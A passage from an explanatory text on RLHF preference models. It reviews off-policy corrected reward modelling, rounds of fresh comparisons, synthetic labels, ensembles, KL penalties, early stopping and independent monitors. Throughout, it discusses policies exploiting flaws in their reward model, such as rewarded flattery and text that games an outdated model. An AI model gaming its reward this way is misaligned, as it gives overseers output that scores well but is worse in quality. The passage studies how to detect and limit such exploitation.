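Lowering the reward for uncertain completions doesn't make the preference model more accurate. Ackermann and colleagues try to improve its accuracy without new labels. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the policy now writes:

1. Train a preference model on comparisons of the starting model's completions, then train the policy with PPO for 100,000 samples.
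2. For each old pair, calculate how likely the current policy is to write both completions, relative to the starting model.
3. Train a new preference model with each pair's loss multiplied by that ratio.
4. Reset the critic, make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and continue PPO. Repeat from step 2.

The ratio in step 2 is called an importance weight:

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

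where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. If the policy has become 20 times as likely to write one completion and half as likely to write the other, the pair has a weight of 10. With enough data, the weighted loss finds the preference model that is best for the current policy's completions, even when no model of that size can be right everywhere.

Ackermann and colleagues used Skywork's 8-billion-parameter preference model as the gold model. The table gives percentage win rates against the datasets' own answers. The first row is the average of three runs, and each of the other rows is from a single run.

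| Policy and task | No retraining | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries (GRPO) | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, short chat | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The gains on summaries are large, and they also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgements, with win rates of 57.0%, 62.9% and 70.4%. Scoring a completion takes no more compute than before, but retraining twice lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes (19%).

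The evidence that the importance weights caused the gains is weaker. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, and retraining the preference model once raised this to 68.6%. Moving the KL penalty's reference without retraining the preference model gave 67.5%, which is most of the improvement.

The weights were also almost equal. Multiplying probability ratios over many tokens gives extreme values, so Ackermann and colleagues capped each raw weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight was therefore $10^{0.001}\approx 1.002$. A pair that the current policy was $e^{100}$ times less likely to write still had a weight of about 0.90.

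Weights this close to 1 can change the training loss only slightly. The new preference model may have helped partly because it made different mistakes from the old one, so text that exploited the old model no longer scored as highly. Retraining with equal weights would test this, but the paper's ablations only reset the critic or moved the KL reference.

The method also requires the starting model's probabilities for the old completions, which are usually unavailable for public datasets that mix completions from many models. And it can't provide judgements about text missing from the old comparisons.

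### Collecting new comparisons in rounds

People can instead compare completions from the current policy, which can be much more informative. In the flattery example from the discussion of exploitation, the expected number of pairs with exactly one flattering completion, out of 1,000 random pairs, rises from 2 at the start to 86 after two updates and 355 after three. Reweighting could make the 2 early pairs count for more, but it would not add any judgements.

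Each round of retraining needs new human labels, and policy training has to wait for them or continue with an outdated preference model. Ramé and colleagues cite Llama 2, for which Meta collected new comparisons as the policy changed, and consider the continual need for annotation a serious drawback. Llama 3 also went through several rounds of sampling and training.

Developers can reduce the cost by having a model label the new pairs. *West-of-N* (2024) builds synthetic pairs from the completions that an existing preference model scores highest and lowest in a sample. In a summarization comparison judged by GPT-4, a policy whose preference model was trained on these pairs and half the human comparisons beat one whose preference model was trained on all the human comparisons.

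Other results are less encouraging. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that samples 10 completions from the policy, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a completion from the largest group as preferred. On average across runs, it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings, by 5 to 8 points, though they had reimplemented the method themselves and it competed with their own. When Baldo and colleagues retrained on synthetic pairs from the policy's completions, quality still rose and then fell. Synthetic labels can be no more accurate than their source, and agreement among the policy's completions is a poor guide to quality once a flaw has become common among them.

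Each additional retraining probably helps less. In a longer single run by Ackermann and colleagues, the win rate rose from 59.7% to 68.6%, 71.7%, 74.4% and 74.9% over four retrainings. These retrainings reused the same labels, so the results may understate how much later rounds would add with fresh human comparisons.

Ensembles could help decide which new pairs people should label, since pairs on which the models' predictions differ should be the most informative. Eisenstein and colleagues report that Gleave and Irving had earlier tried ensembles in reward modelling and got negative results, which they attributed to shared pretraining. This method would never select pairs like C, which every model overrates, so some pairs should be chosen at random.

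### A stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop

A stronger KL penalty requires no extra models, passes or labels, but it also discourages changes that the preference model scores correctly, because it depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Coste and colleagues' single-model runs at a KL weight of 0.2 show the drawback of relying on the penalty alone. Ackermann and colleagues found that tuning the KL weight improved PPO, but no setting matched their method, even though they had not tuned that method's KL weight.

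Eisenstein and colleagues give the clearest evidence that an ensemble helps beyond what the KL penalty achieves. They trained a separate policy to near convergence at each of several KL weights. Ensembles of differently pretrained reward models generally gave better scores at the same distance from the starting model, so their advantage did not come only from keeping the policy closer to it.

Early stopping keeps the best checkpoint and discards the rest of the run. It can't raise the peak score, but it avoids the collapse that follows, and some published gains look smaller when compared with it. PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint, and Dynalize's lead over early stopping was modest. Coste and colleagues' gains of 30% and 75% compare final scores. Where the single reward model had passed its peak, those gains include losses that drawing fewer samples would have avoided.

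To stop training at the right time, a developer needs a measure of quality other than the training reward. Comparing 200 completions from each of ten checkpoints with the starting model's takes 2,000 human judgements. Each win rate has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse in quality but too large to choose between neighbouring checkpoints.

A second preference model is cheaper, but it may share the first one's errors. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n tests, preference models overrated a completion more when they shared pretraining with the model that chose it. Different pretraining alone is not enough, since the larger judge trained on the same comparisons missed declines that PaLM 2 detected. A monitor should therefore differ from the reward model in both pretraining and preference data, and people should regularly check for habits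 that even this monitor rewards.
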